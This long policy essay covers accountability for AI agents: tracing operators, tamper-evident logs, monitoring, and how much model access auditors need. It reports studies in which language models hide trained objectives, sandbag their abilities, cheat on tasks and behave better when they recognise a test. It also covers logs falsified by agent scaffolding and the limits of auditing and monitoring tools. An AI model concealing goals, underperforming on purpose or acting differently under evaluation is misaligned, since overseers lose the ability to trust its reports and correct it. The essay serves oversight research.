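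*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* requires authorities to give both agencies a valid legal instrument before they disclose anything, but it does not list the offences that would justify one. It warns that a power meant for serious crime could spread to minor infractions and civil disputes. Neither agency notifies the person being traced. Each agency can log its own half of a trace, but no overseer can currently combine the two logs to check whether the whole trace was proper. The paper recommends an independent body with that power, regular reviews of the tracing rules and published statistics.

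The paper borrows the proportionality test from constitutional law to choose between identity systems. The same test could decide individual requests for an operator's name. A court would ask whether the request has a proper purpose, whether the name would serve it, whether a less intrusive step would do, and whether the benefit outweighs the loss of privacy.

Recovering an unpaid hotel bill is a proper purpose. But the vendor could forward the Lisbon hotel's complaint to the travel company without naming anyone, so an immediate order for the customer's name would probably fail on the third question. If the travel company ignored the complaint, the hotel would have a good case for learning the company's name, but perhaps not the customer's. If an agent is emptying pensioners' bank accounts, every day of delay does more harm, so a court could justify ordering disclosure at once.

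Requests from abroad to trace an agent are harder to handle. The Chinese system's builders argue that a country whose courts effectively control tracing should refuse requests from countries whose courts do not, unless the request first passes the receiving country's own legal test. They predict that agents' identities will stop being useful across those borders. When they wrote, no countries had agreed to recognise each other's agent identities. If the Lisbon booking had come from an agent registered in China, the hotel could have checked that a verified person was behind it but would have had no established way to learn who.

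## What records should agents leave, and what makes them trustworthy?

An investigator who knows whose agent booked Lisbon still has to find out why the bill came to 2,600 euros. They would look in the agent's activity log, a time-ordered record of what the agent received, did and had permission to do. The travel company writes that log and may be at fault, so the investigator also needs a way to check that the log is accurate.

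### What a log should contain

To reconstruct an event, an outsider needs to know:

- the operator, the agent product, the instance and the exact model version
- the permission in force at the time, with its limits and expiry
- the inputs, including the user's request, the standing instructions and any text the agent read along the way
- each tool call with its details, such as the price, and the result
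- the sub-agents the agent started and what it asked each of them to do
- any human approval, and exactly what the person approved
- the time of each entry, from synchronised clocks, so that the airline's records line up with the travel company's

Suppose the Lisbon agent left the log below. Each entry would also include the operator's name, the instance and the versions of the agent and the model.

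| Entry | Time (UTC) | Event | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02:07 | Customer's request | "A week in Lisbon for at most 1,500 euros" |
| 2 | 14:02:08 | Permission loaded | Flights and hotel; limit 1,500 euros; expires 18:00 |
| 3 | 14:02:31 | Tool call: book flights | 1,150 euros; under the limit, so no approval requested; confirmed |
| 4 | 14:02:32 | Sub-agent started | Task: "Seven nights in central Lisbon, up to 1,500 euros" |
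| 5 | 14:03:10 | Tool call by sub-agent: book hotel | 1,450 euros; under the limit, so no approval requested; confirmed |
| 6 | 14:03:12 | Message to customer | "Your trip is booked. Total: 2,600 euros" |

Here the travel company's code compared each purchase with the whole budget and never added the two purchases together. An investigator could not have established this from a log that listed only the bookings and their prices. *Auditable Agents* proves more generally that if a log format omits one field that a rule depends on, nobody can decide from the log whether the agent followed the rule, however many events the log contains. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, a survey of 90 studies, therefore treat permissions as a separate category. A log that names the agent meets their criterion only if it also records what the agent was allowed to do.

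Ezell and colleagues recommend separate logs for each component. If the scaffolding had dropped the budget from the request, the model's log would show only a request with no budget. They also recommend recording a tool's state, such as the contents of a shopping cart, before and after the agent uses it.

To protect their customers, operators may prefer to log hashes of the inputs and outputs instead of the text itself. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, takes this approach. A hash lets an investigator confirm that a text someone else has kept is the original, but it doesn't reveal the text. If hidden instructions on the hotel's page had misled the agent and nobody had kept a copy of the page, an investigator couldn't recover those instructions from the hash.

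The draft also requires each entry to record whether the software wrote it before, during or after the action. If an operator claims that its system blocked a payment, an entry written beforehand is much better evidence of a working check than one added later.

### Making later changes visible

A hash chain links every entry to the one before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), r(i))

Here r(i) is the text of entry i, H is the hash function and h(i) is the resulting hash. The chain begins with a fixed starting value, h(0).

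Suppose the travel company later changes the hotel price in entry 5 from 1,450 to 350 euros. This changes h(5) and, because the software uses each hash to calculate the next, every later hash in the log. Anyone who recalculates the chain will find that it no longer matches the stored hashes.

But the company could quickly recalculate the stored hashes too. The chain therefore protects the log only if someone else already has a copy of a recent hash. If the company sends its latest hash to an outside timestamping service every hour, it can secretly rewrite at most the last hour of entries. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that even if a log run within the operator's own systems is tamper-evident, people who rely on it still have to trust the operator.

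Checking one old entry in a chain can mean recalculating all the later ones. A Merkle tree avoids this. The software hashes each entry, combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until only one hash, the root, is left. For four entries with hashes a, b, c and d:

root = H(H(a, b), H(c, d))

To prove that the third entry belongs to the log, the company supplies the entry, d and H(a, b). The investigator calculates c from the entry, combines it with d, combines the result with H(a, b) and compares the outcome with the root. Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof. Since 2^20 is 1,048,576, the proof for one entry among a million contains about 20 hashes, which take up 640 bytes with the common SHA-256 function. The investigator doesn't have to see the other entries, which may concern other customers.

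These methods are well established. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier work in which a log of 80 million events needed only 3 kilobytes of proof. Certificate Transparency uses Merkle trees to keep a public record of billions of website certificates.

### An unaltered log can still be wrong

Hash chains and Merkle trees can reveal changes made after the software wrote an entry, but not that an entry was false from the start or was never written. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which combines both methods with outside copies of the Merkle root, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

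In *Hearsay*, a study of coding agents, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to one agent's scaffolding and made the scaffolding falsify its own log as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

Logs can also be incomplete by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts only one tool call at a time. When the model sent several at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of runs, 19 of 28 logs lacked tool calls that the model had made, mostly for this reason. Across all the agents tested, 33 of 365 unaltered logs would have misled a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent. The agents were doing short programming tasks, so the share could be quite different for agents that book travel.

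Careful reading is an unreliable way to detect altered logs. Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 logs, and panels of three people, deciding by majority vote, detected 37% of the changes. One AI model detected 85%, but it also flagged 42% of the unaltered logs as altered.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that no method can confirm from an agent's log alone that the agent followed the rules. In one version of a day, the agent makes two permitted purchases and logs both. In another, it also makes a forbidden purchase and doesn't log it. The two logs are identical, so any method that relies on the log alone must reach the same verdict on both days, and a verdict that the agent followed the rules would be wrong on the second. Proving a violation is easier because it takes only one authenticated purchase and a complete list of permissions that doesn't include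 it.

Commercial logs can have more ordinary gaps. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes agents that checked the identities of applicants for a consumer credit product. An internal audit found that the agents' tool calls were logged but that nobody could match the logs to decisions about individual applicants. None of the agent frameworks involved could produce a usable record of each decision without extra software. The builders ended up recording the messages between agents, because several agents contributed to each decision.

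### Getting a second account

The remedy is to have someone other than the agent and its operator record the same events. One way is to put the recorder at points the agent can't avoid. Dai and colleagues logged all traffic between the scaffolding and the model, every program the agent started, and every file it changed. They then compared this ledger with the agent's own log to find events the log had omitted and entries missing from the ledger, which might be fabricated.

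With the rules fixed in advance, this comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. In an earlier test, rules also set in advance wrongly flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs, so each log format needs careful preparation. The ledger has to be slightly larger than the logs it checks, so storing both takes roughly twice the space.

An operator that runs its own ledger could also falsify it. To test for this, the researchers compared the ledger with the model provider's stored copies of 708 model calls, and all of them matched exactly. In the Lisbon case, an investigator could compare the travel company's log with the developer's copy in the same way, if the developer had not yet deleted it.

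The other way is to collect receipts from the businesses the agent deals with. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that the service receiving an agent's request sign a receipt with its own key. The receipt contains the time, the outcome, and hashes of the request and the response. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, then adds it to a public Merkle log. Each receipt is 467 bytes and takes about half a millisecond to create.

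How much protection a receipt gives depends on who signs it. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the software running the agent signs the receipts. The model doesn't have the key, so this exposes any tool call it invents, but it gives no protection against a dishonest operator. If the Lisbon hotel signed the receipt instead, the travel company couldn't later claim that the agent had booked a cheaper room. Receipts can also help honest operators. *AUDITA* (2026) traces the approach to PeerReview, a system in which computers sign the messages they exchange and witnesses check the logs, so a computer that behaved correctly can always refute a false accusation.

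Figuera acknowledges several weaknesses. An agent that avoids participating services leaves no receipts, and a service could conspire with the operator to issue false ones. The public log might also return only ten receipts when there are twenty. The main weakness is that no services had adopted the scheme when he described it, because they have little reason to. Regulators would also have difficulty if the owner were a fraudster. Only the owner can decrypt the receipts, so the regulator would have to ask each service for its own copy.

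Separate records are especially useful for checking approvals. In an invented example from Zhao, a firm claims that a person approves every email its agent sends to outsiders. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its own chat window, which alone would suggest that the email was approved. The mail gateway shows that the email was delivered, but the server that issues permissions has no matching approval. If the server's log is complete, this email disproves the firm's claim.

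### Who should hold the logs?

There are three main arrangements: the operator keeps its logs and produces them on request, an independent third party holds them, or a regulator receives them in a continuous feed.

| | Operator | Third party | Regulator's feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Lowest, since nobody moves the data | Storage fees and secure transfer | Highest, with public systems and staff to process everything |
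| Privacy | No new organisation sees the data | One more holder, though encryption can hide the contents | The state holds records of people it doesn't suspect of anything |
| Retention | The operator may delete logs early or close down | Logs survive the operator while someone pays for them | The regulator decides |
| Security | Many small targets; the operator can alter its logs | A larger target; the operator can't alter stored logs | The largest target, holding many companies' data |

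Leaving logs with operators is cheap, but an authority has to know which operator to ask and then trust what it receives. A third party solves the trust problem if it is independent of the operator. *AGTP-LOG* (2026), another draft submitted to the IETF, has the platform that runs the log sign the entries, so an agent can't forge its own. But if the travel company controls that platform, the hotel still has to trust the travel company.

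Chan and colleagues suggest data trusts, in which users or their representatives decide how others may use the records. They would also vary what each party sees. A researcher might get only statistics, while an investigator who shows a compelling need could get records that identify people.

Unlike the other arrangements, a continuous feed would let the regulator quickly spot a model fault that recurs at many companies. Financial supervisors already have something similar in the Consolidated Audit Trail, which collects orders and trades in US shares and options. But agents' logs are much less uniform and more personal than share orders, and there could be far more of them. A company that handles 10,000 bookings a day, with 100 log entries each, would write a million entries a day. At 64 kilobytes each, the maximum Sharif recommends, they would take up 64 gigabytes. One company can store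 that, but a regulator collecting the same amount from 10,000 companies would receive 640 terabytes every day.

I think the best default combines the first two arrangements. The operator would keep the logs' contents, and an independent body would keep only the hourly hashes, which cost almost nothing to store and reveal nothing useful about customers. Hotels, airlines and model developers would keep their own records for comparison. Full logs could go to a third party where a mistake would do serious harm or the operator might disappear.

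Anyone who holds the records must handle requests to delete personal data. Sharif proposes replacing the deleted text with a marker, called a tombstone, that keeps the chain intact. The draft also allows the log to keep a hash of the original text. If that text was short and predictable, such as a name, someone might recover it by hashing likely guesses, so the deletion may be incomplete.

### Monitoring agents as they act

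Regulators could require operators to monitor their agents and report certain events, which could give regulators early warnings without sending them every log. Chan and colleagues' examples of what a monitor could flag include unusually large transactions, heavy use of computing power and agents that start many sub-agents. Monitors that combine data on several agents could also look for correlated price changes, a possible sign of collusion.

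Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that companies don't yet have the systems to monitor agents at scale. In March, an agent inside Meta exposed sensitive company and user data for two hours before anyone caught it. Monitoring also uses computing power. Anthropic's filters for harmful outputs once added 23% to the cost of running a model. The company cut this to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a heavier one only on suspicious cases.

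People still have to review the alerts. In cybersecurity, analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and 71% of staff in monitoring centres report burnout. Srikumar and Nguyen therefore want companies to match monitoring to risk, watching an agent that checks loan applications much more closely than one that summarises meetings.

They point out that cybersecurity teams also save money by sampling, for instance by logging one in every thousand network packets. Sampling is fine for spotting broad trends, but a log of one booking in a thousand would almost certainly not include the Lisbon one. For agents that spend money, operators should log every purchase and save space elsewhere, such as on repeated searches.

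Supervision through alerts can fail if operators set their own thresholds, because they may set them too high. A regulator would need to set the thresholds itself and occasionally compare the alerts with the underlying logs.

### Attempts at a shared format

Investigators can combine logs from several companies only if the entries are comparable. Engineers have proposed several formats, but none is in general use. Sharif's draft has twelve mandatory fields, including the time, the agent's identifier, the type of action, the outcome and the previous entry's hash. The model version is optional, and the draft does not require the permission in force. An operator could therefore follow the format and still leave out facts that an investigator needs in the Lisbon case.

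*AIVS*, a rival draft by Stone (2026), packages a whole session with its hash chain, a signature and a small program for checking them. Kühlewind and Birkholz focus on linking records across companies.

The IETF working group's draft on agent identity is further along and requires tamper-evident audit records. But Zhao notes that the draft's minimum fields include the action an agent requested and omit the details that determine its effect, such as an email's recipient. Zhao wants these details added and wants each operator to name an independent second source of records for every important type of action.

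Formal standards for AI logging are also close to completion. According to Zhao, the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, reached its final draft stage in August 2026, and the European one, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval in late September. The European standard could matter most for regulators because Article 12 of the EU AI Act is so general.

Even a common format won't make logs fully comparable. Wang and colleagues warn that entries with the same structure can have different meanings. One company might write "approved" when a customer clicks a button, while another might write it when its software finds no rule against the purchase.

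### Is it better to limit agents than to record them?

Some engineers would rather restrict what agents can do than monitor them. An agent can run in a sandbox, a closed environment with no access to other systems, or use a payment card that declines charges above a fixed total. Such a card would have prevented the Lisbon customer's 2,600-euro bill, whereas even a perfect log would only have helped explain it afterwards. Limits also protect privacy, because they work without a detailed history of what people asked their agents to do.

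Srikumar and Nguyen reply that limits protect only against failures that someone predicted. The Hugging Face intrusion supports their point. OpenAI had meant to keep its agents isolated, and when that failed, investigators relied on transcripts to work out what the agents had done. Limits can also be implemented incorrectly. In the sample log above, the travel company had a spending limit, but its code applied the limit to each purchase separately.

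Software that enforces limits by checking an action before allowing it can log the decision at the same time. *Auditable Agents* reports on one such system, Aegis, which blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared test and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless tool calls. It also produced signed, hash-chained records. Aegis typically delayed a tool call by 8.3 milliseconds, compared with the 1 to 30 seconds a model usually takes to respond.

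Tight limits and a brief log are probably enough for an agent that only summarises meeting notes. An agent that can spend a customer's money should have a hard limit on its total spending, and the bank that enforces the limit should keep its own record of every payment.

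## How much access to a model does an audit need?

A complete log might show that the Lisbon agent received the customer's budget correctly and overspent anyway. If the travel company's code worked and no web page misled the agent, the fault is probably in the model, which may have read 1,500 euros as a price per person. An auditor would want to know how often the model makes this mistake and what causes it. The developer could let the auditor send the model test bookings, or also let them examine its internals. Developers resist this second kind of access because it could expose trade secrets, so regulators need to know which questions require it.

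### What an auditor can test at each level

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) was the first full statement that auditors need more than a model's outputs. It distinguishes three depths of access to the model and adds "outside-the-box" access to the data, documents and people around it.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it would allow in the Lisbon case |
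|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's answers to any input | Send thousands of bookings with differently worded budgets and count the mistakes |
| Grey-box | Some internal signals, such as the probability of each possible next word | See how close the model came to misreading a budget that it got right |
| White-box | All activations, weights and architecture, and the ability to retrain the model | Search systematically for wordings that cause the mistake, and look for where the model represents the budget |
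| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents, internal test results and help from staff | Check whether the training examples mostly quoted prices per person, and whether the developer already knew of the problem |

An auditor with white-box access can read a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates as it processes an input. The auditor can also calculate gradients, which show how a small change to the input or the weights would change the output. Using gradients to search for inputs that make the model fail is usually much faster than trial and error. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by searching this way on open-weight models, then trying the attacks on the closed ones.

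Casper and colleagues raise several objections to audits that rely only on a model's outputs. A model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so the result depends on which ones the auditor thinks to test. The auditor can't distinguish the model's behavior from the effects of the filters around it. A developer that knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. The model's explanations of its own behavior are also unreliable.

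Querying a model can reveal a fault but can't rule one out. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to users' politics. Even a thousand even-handed answers wouldn't guarantee that the next one would be even-handed too. Finding no trace of the user's politics in the model's activations would be stronger evidence that it treats conservatives and liberals alike.

Some writers defend black-box audits. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, consider black-box access the minimum for any audit and point out that it gives evidence about the actual system, works for any kind of model, and lets auditors repeat queries easily. *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a blog post by mathbabe, whose company does such audits, dismisses the paper by Casper and colleagues as the work of academics writing about something that mostly happens outside universities.

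A regulator who only wants to know how often the booking model misreads a budget could probably find out from a few thousand test bookings. Auditing is harder when a model behaves well in the test and badly elsewhere.

### What auditing games have found

Researchers compare levels of access using auditing games. One group plants a behaviour in a model, and another group tries to find it without being told what it is. Since the organisers know the answer, they can score the result.

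Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025 with four teams. They had trained a model to pursue high training scores at the expense of what its developers wanted, and then to conceal this. Three of the four teams found the hidden objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). Access to the model's weights and training data helped teams succeed, while the team that could only query the model through its API, the interface ordinary customers use, failed (Goyal and colleagues).

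This is good evidence that deeper access can help, but only one team lacked it, and that team may have been less skilled or less lucky. The comparison also combines two kinds of access, so it doesn't show whether a regulator should demand the weights, the training data or both.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a later, harder game, which tested whether auditors could recognise models that hide their abilities, or "sandbag". The team, led by the UK AI Security Institute, gave its auditors five models and 160 working hours. The auditors could question the models and read their activations, but classified only one of the five correctly. Questioning failed because the sandbagging models convincingly imitated a weaker model. Tools that read the activations did better, but also raised false alarms about honest models.

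The auditors then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer brought out the full ability of every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so the auditors still classified only two of the five correctly. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this kind of training more for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. That may be enough for a regulator worried about dangerous abilities, who needs to know what the model can do at its best.

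AuditBench replaced the human auditors with an AI investigator, so the game could be run thousands of times. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and not to admit it. The investigator could make ten guesses about each model. With ordinary chat alone, it found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which was black-box, raised this to 58.0%. It had another AI model write many varied openings, which the audited model continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format.

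White-box tools did less well. They helped on the models that were easiest to audit, where average success rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models with stronger training against confessing, the investigator did slightly worse with them than with chat alone. It often followed false leads in the noisy internal data or failed to turn a real clue into the right guess.

These results show that a right to inspect a model's internals does little for an auditor who lacks good tools and the skill to use them. They don't show that internal access is useless, because the investigator ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a more capable one might make better use of it. "Black-box" access can also mean different things. The most successful tool in the study fed the model plain text without the chat format, which an ordinary chat window doesn't allow, so a law that gave auditors only customer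 access could deny them that tool.

### Can data and computing power replace access?

A company that refuses to open its model might offer the auditor more queries instead. Goyal and colleagues tested how good a bargain this would be. They trained a small neural network, called a probe, to act as the auditor, and varied three things:

- access: the probe saw only the model's answer, then also the numerical scores or probabilities behind it, then the model's hidden layers one at a time, starting nearest the output
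- data: the number of queries or conversations the probe could learn from
- computing power: the size of the probe

They tried every combination of access and data and measured how well the probe did. Combinations with equal results form a curve. If the curve runs from much access and little data to little access and much data, an auditor can use more of one to make up for having less of the other.

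The probes had three tasks. In the first, they estimated a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups:

gap = |average for group A − average for group B|

If a model approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other, the gap is 0.15. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers (models that sort inputs into two categories) with different gaps, and allowed the probe 4 to 100 queries per estimate.

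The next task was to catch a developer who cheats by reporting the model's answer to a different case from the one the auditor asked about. The researchers chose substitute cases that were similar to the originals but produced the opposite answer with about the same confidence. They used 1,500 small classifiers.

Finally, the researchers tested whether the probes could detect lies by four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters: Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen. They used existing conversations in which a model had to say whether a statement was true, sometimes under instructions to deceive. They counted a wrong answer as a lie only if the model was under those instructions and answered the same question correctly when it wasn't.

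The table shows how much each resource helped. For the fairness task, the figures are reductions in the average error of the estimated gap. For the other two tasks, they refer to the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen dishonest answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

| Task | More access | More data | More computing power |
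|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10 with larger probes | Error falls by 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Swapped answers | Score rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helps |
| Lies | The first hidden layer adds 0.13; each further layer adds 0.01 or less | Adds 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them | Adds at most 0.035 with the most data |

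The fairness result makes sense because the gap is in the model's outputs, so an auditor who can collect enough of them has little need to look inside. Detecting swapped answers, however, depended on access to the model's internals. A probe that saw only the final answers did no better than guessing, regardless of its size or the number of answers it saw, because the developer had chosen plausible substitutes. It is much harder to choose a substitute whose internal signals also fit the original question.

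Lie detection falls in between. With 3,000 conversations but no hidden layers, the probes scored 0.90 on average. They scored 0.92 with only 100 conversations and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 conversations and one layer. Extra data made up for most of the missing access but usually not all of it. From the text alone, the probe scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, so a rule based on tests of Gemma might give Mistral's auditors too little access.

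With full access and all the data, the lie detectors scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on but only 0.67 on other kinds. They did little better than guessing on one kind, in which a model avoids its usual answer because a user has harmful intentions. More data often made the results on unfamiliar lies slightly worse, apparently because the detectors had learned the peculiarities of the training examples. An investigator shouldn't treat a positive result from such a detector as proof that a booking agent lied.

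The study has other limits. The classifiers in the first two tasks had only five inputs each and were very different from the model behind a booking agent. The auditors were simulated, and they learned from examples that the researchers had already labelled as honest or dishonest. A real auditor may not have such labelled examples. The simulated auditors' deepest access was to the hidden layers. They could not retrain the model or examine its training data, the kinds of access that helped most in the human auditing games.

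Even so, the results are a good argument against applying one access rule to every audit. To check whether a booking agent offers women worse prices, a regulator could insist on a large number of queries without asking for access to the model's internals. But a regulator who suspects that the developer is passing off another model's answers needs that access, or some other proof of which model is running.

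### How much an audit's conclusion is worth

Policymakers need a shorthand for all this, and two papers from January 2026 each offer one. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three levels of access that a developer can give an outside evaluator. The levels cover information and time as well as the model itself, and each includes everything in the level before it.

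| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries, written reasoning, versions without safety training, safety filters on or off | Word probabilities, retraining on the evaluator's own data | All activations and gradients, full control over retraining |
| Information | System prompt, tools and permissions, topics in the training data, safeguards | Detailed test methods, settings for tools and data access | Contents of the training data, design of the scaffolding, full internal test reports |
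| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |
| Suitable for | Minor updates or low-risk models | Large jumps in ability | Cases where the decision to release depends on the result |

Charnock and colleagues match these levels to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. Under the code, 20 working days is enough for most evaluations. Evaluators have had much less time than that. In 2025 Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues believe that leading developers could already offer AL2. They knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model.

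They also doubt that one kind of access can replace another. For example, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave is very hard to find through queries, even if the auditor has all the training data. This is compatible with the trade-offs Goyal and colleagues measured, because they studied a different question. An auditor can estimate an average by collecting more answers, but finding a rare trigger requires either luck or inspecting the model's internals.

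*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how far outsiders can rely on an audit's conclusion. The levels apply to a whole company, because a developer may use riskier models internally than the one it offers for audit.

| Level | Typical length and access | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; queries and a few internal documents | Obvious dangerous abilities, basic failures in safeguards | Deliberate concealment, gaps between documents and practice |
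| AAL-2 | Months; grey-box access, internal records, staff interviews | Negligence, selective reporting of test results | Problems in areas the auditors didn't sample, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years; white-box access, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

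Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year, and neither was feasible when they wrote. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for developers of advanced models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

The outside investigation at OpenAI shows how uneven real access can be. The METR and Redwood team interviewed staff and read unredacted transcripts, which is typical of AAL-2. But it had six days and could not query the main model, so on those points it fell short of AAL-1. Because a single grade would have hidden these differences, regulators would do better to require each audit report to list what the auditors saw, how long they had and what access the company refused.

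### Auditing an agent and not only its model

Even an AAL-4 audit of the developer could miss the cause of the Lisbon overspending. In the sample log, the error was in the travel company's spending check, so the model could have been faultless. The model's developer did not help write that check and might never have seen it.

Brundage and colleagues use the term "configuration drift" for a related problem, in which the system around a model changes while the model stays the same. A new tool, a looser filter or a different system prompt can make an agent riskier. They also warn that a system made of safe parts is not always safe. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still carry it out when scaffolding splits the request into many small steps.

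An auditor examining an agent therefore needs several things that an audit of the model would not supply:

- the standing instructions, including earlier versions
- every tool the agent can use and the permissions attached to it
- the scaffolding code, especially the parts that pass on limits and request approval
- anything the agent remembers from earlier sessions
- live records, to check that the agent customers use is the one under audit

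Charnock and colleagues include the system prompt, tools and permissions in AL1, the lowest level of access, but the full design of the scaffolding only in AL3. This order reflects what developers consider secret. For an agent that spends money, it would make sense to ask for the scaffolding first, because reading a few hundred lines of payment code takes less work than interpreting a large model's activations.

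Such an audit also involves two companies, since the travel company can't inspect the internals of the model it rents and the developer doesn't know how each customer has set it up. An auditor could start with the travel company and run the agent in a test environment with fake payments. The auditor could then replace one part at a time, first the instructions, then the scaffolding, then the model, to see which replacement stops the overspending. The auditor would need to involve the developer only if replacing the model stopped it.

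Audits of the surrounding system have practical advantages. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares audits of models with audits of the systems around them, which cover logging, access controls, monitoring and incident response. Audits of models need scarce specialists, and their conclusions go out of date quickly as people find new ways to attack the models. Ordinary IT auditors can do much of the work on the surrounding systems, where controls change more slowly. The paper is about large developers, but the same should hold for a travel company.

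Cost is another reason to audit models separately from the agents built on them. Few operators of booking agents could pay $300,000 for an audit. But almost all prominent agents run on three families of models, so a regulator could have auditors examine each model in depth once and let every operator rely on the result. Each operator would then need only a cheaper check of its own agent's instructions, permissions and logs. The auditors would have to name the exact model version they examined, and their result would have to lapse when the developer changed the model.

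Some evaluators want to go further and work inside the developer. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion, because the agents involved ran on a model still in development. It calls for giving evaluators the same access as employees. Apollo Research is preparing to offer this service, so it stands to benefit from this conclusion, but its point about timing is correct. Embedding could make evaluators less independent. Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a few embedded evaluators who see more and a larger number of outside auditors who see less but depend less on the company.

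### When the model recognises the test

Black-box audits may not show how a language model behaves in practice, because many models can now detect when they are being tested, and some then act differently. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) recounts a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model because the model so often said that it was being tested. Cen and Alur listed as a strength of black-box audits that their results are sure to match how a system behaves in practice, which was a reasonable assumption for a program that scores loan applications.

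A small experiment on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 suggests how large the effect can be. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that the model cheated in 34% of attempts at a task it could complete by cheating, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. The work took a couple of days, and its author calls it very tentative.

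Tests can make models look better or worse than they are in real use. OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but results improved substantially when it was also told correctly what the test measured, and worsened substantially when that description was wrong.

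The two findings may be consistent, because peralice added a line telling Fable 5.2 that the benchmark measured its behaviour, a strong hint about what the examiner wanted to see. If Hsu and Arnesen are right, auditors should worry most about a model guessing a test's purpose, and hiding that it is a test may help less than they hope.

Access to a model's internals helps auditors notice when it recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) examined 35 open-weight models and found that a simple probe of their activations could distinguish tests from real tasks. Anthropic uses a similar approach on its own models. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, internal signals linked recognition of a test to something the model chose to do, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema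 (2026) takes these figures from Anthropic's report and complains that it doesn't estimate how much the recognition changed the model's behaviour.

Correcting for test recognition is harder than detecting it. Some researchers have altered a model's activations to make it behave more as it would in real use. But *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* found that altering a single layer barely changed behaviour in the three models where this was tried, so an auditor may need to alter many layers at once. That requires full white-box access, and the altered model is not exactly the one customers use.

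An auditor could use live records to check whether test results are reliable, without understanding the model's internals. The auditor would take a sample of real bookings, build test bookings that resemble them and compare how often the agent exceeds the budget in each. A large difference would mean the test results were unreliable. OpenAI could do this because it has records of both its tests and its customers' use. An outside auditor of a rented model would need to get the real bookings from operators such as the travel company, with customers' names removed but enough detail to judge each booking.

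## What access to models can governments demand today?

Auditors have mostly seen what developers agreed to show them. Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually grant deeper access through individual contracts whose terms are rarely public, and that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. A government can instead require access by law, and the EU has gone furthest. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand access to a general-purpose model, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. The United States and the United Kingdom still depend largely on agreements with the companies.

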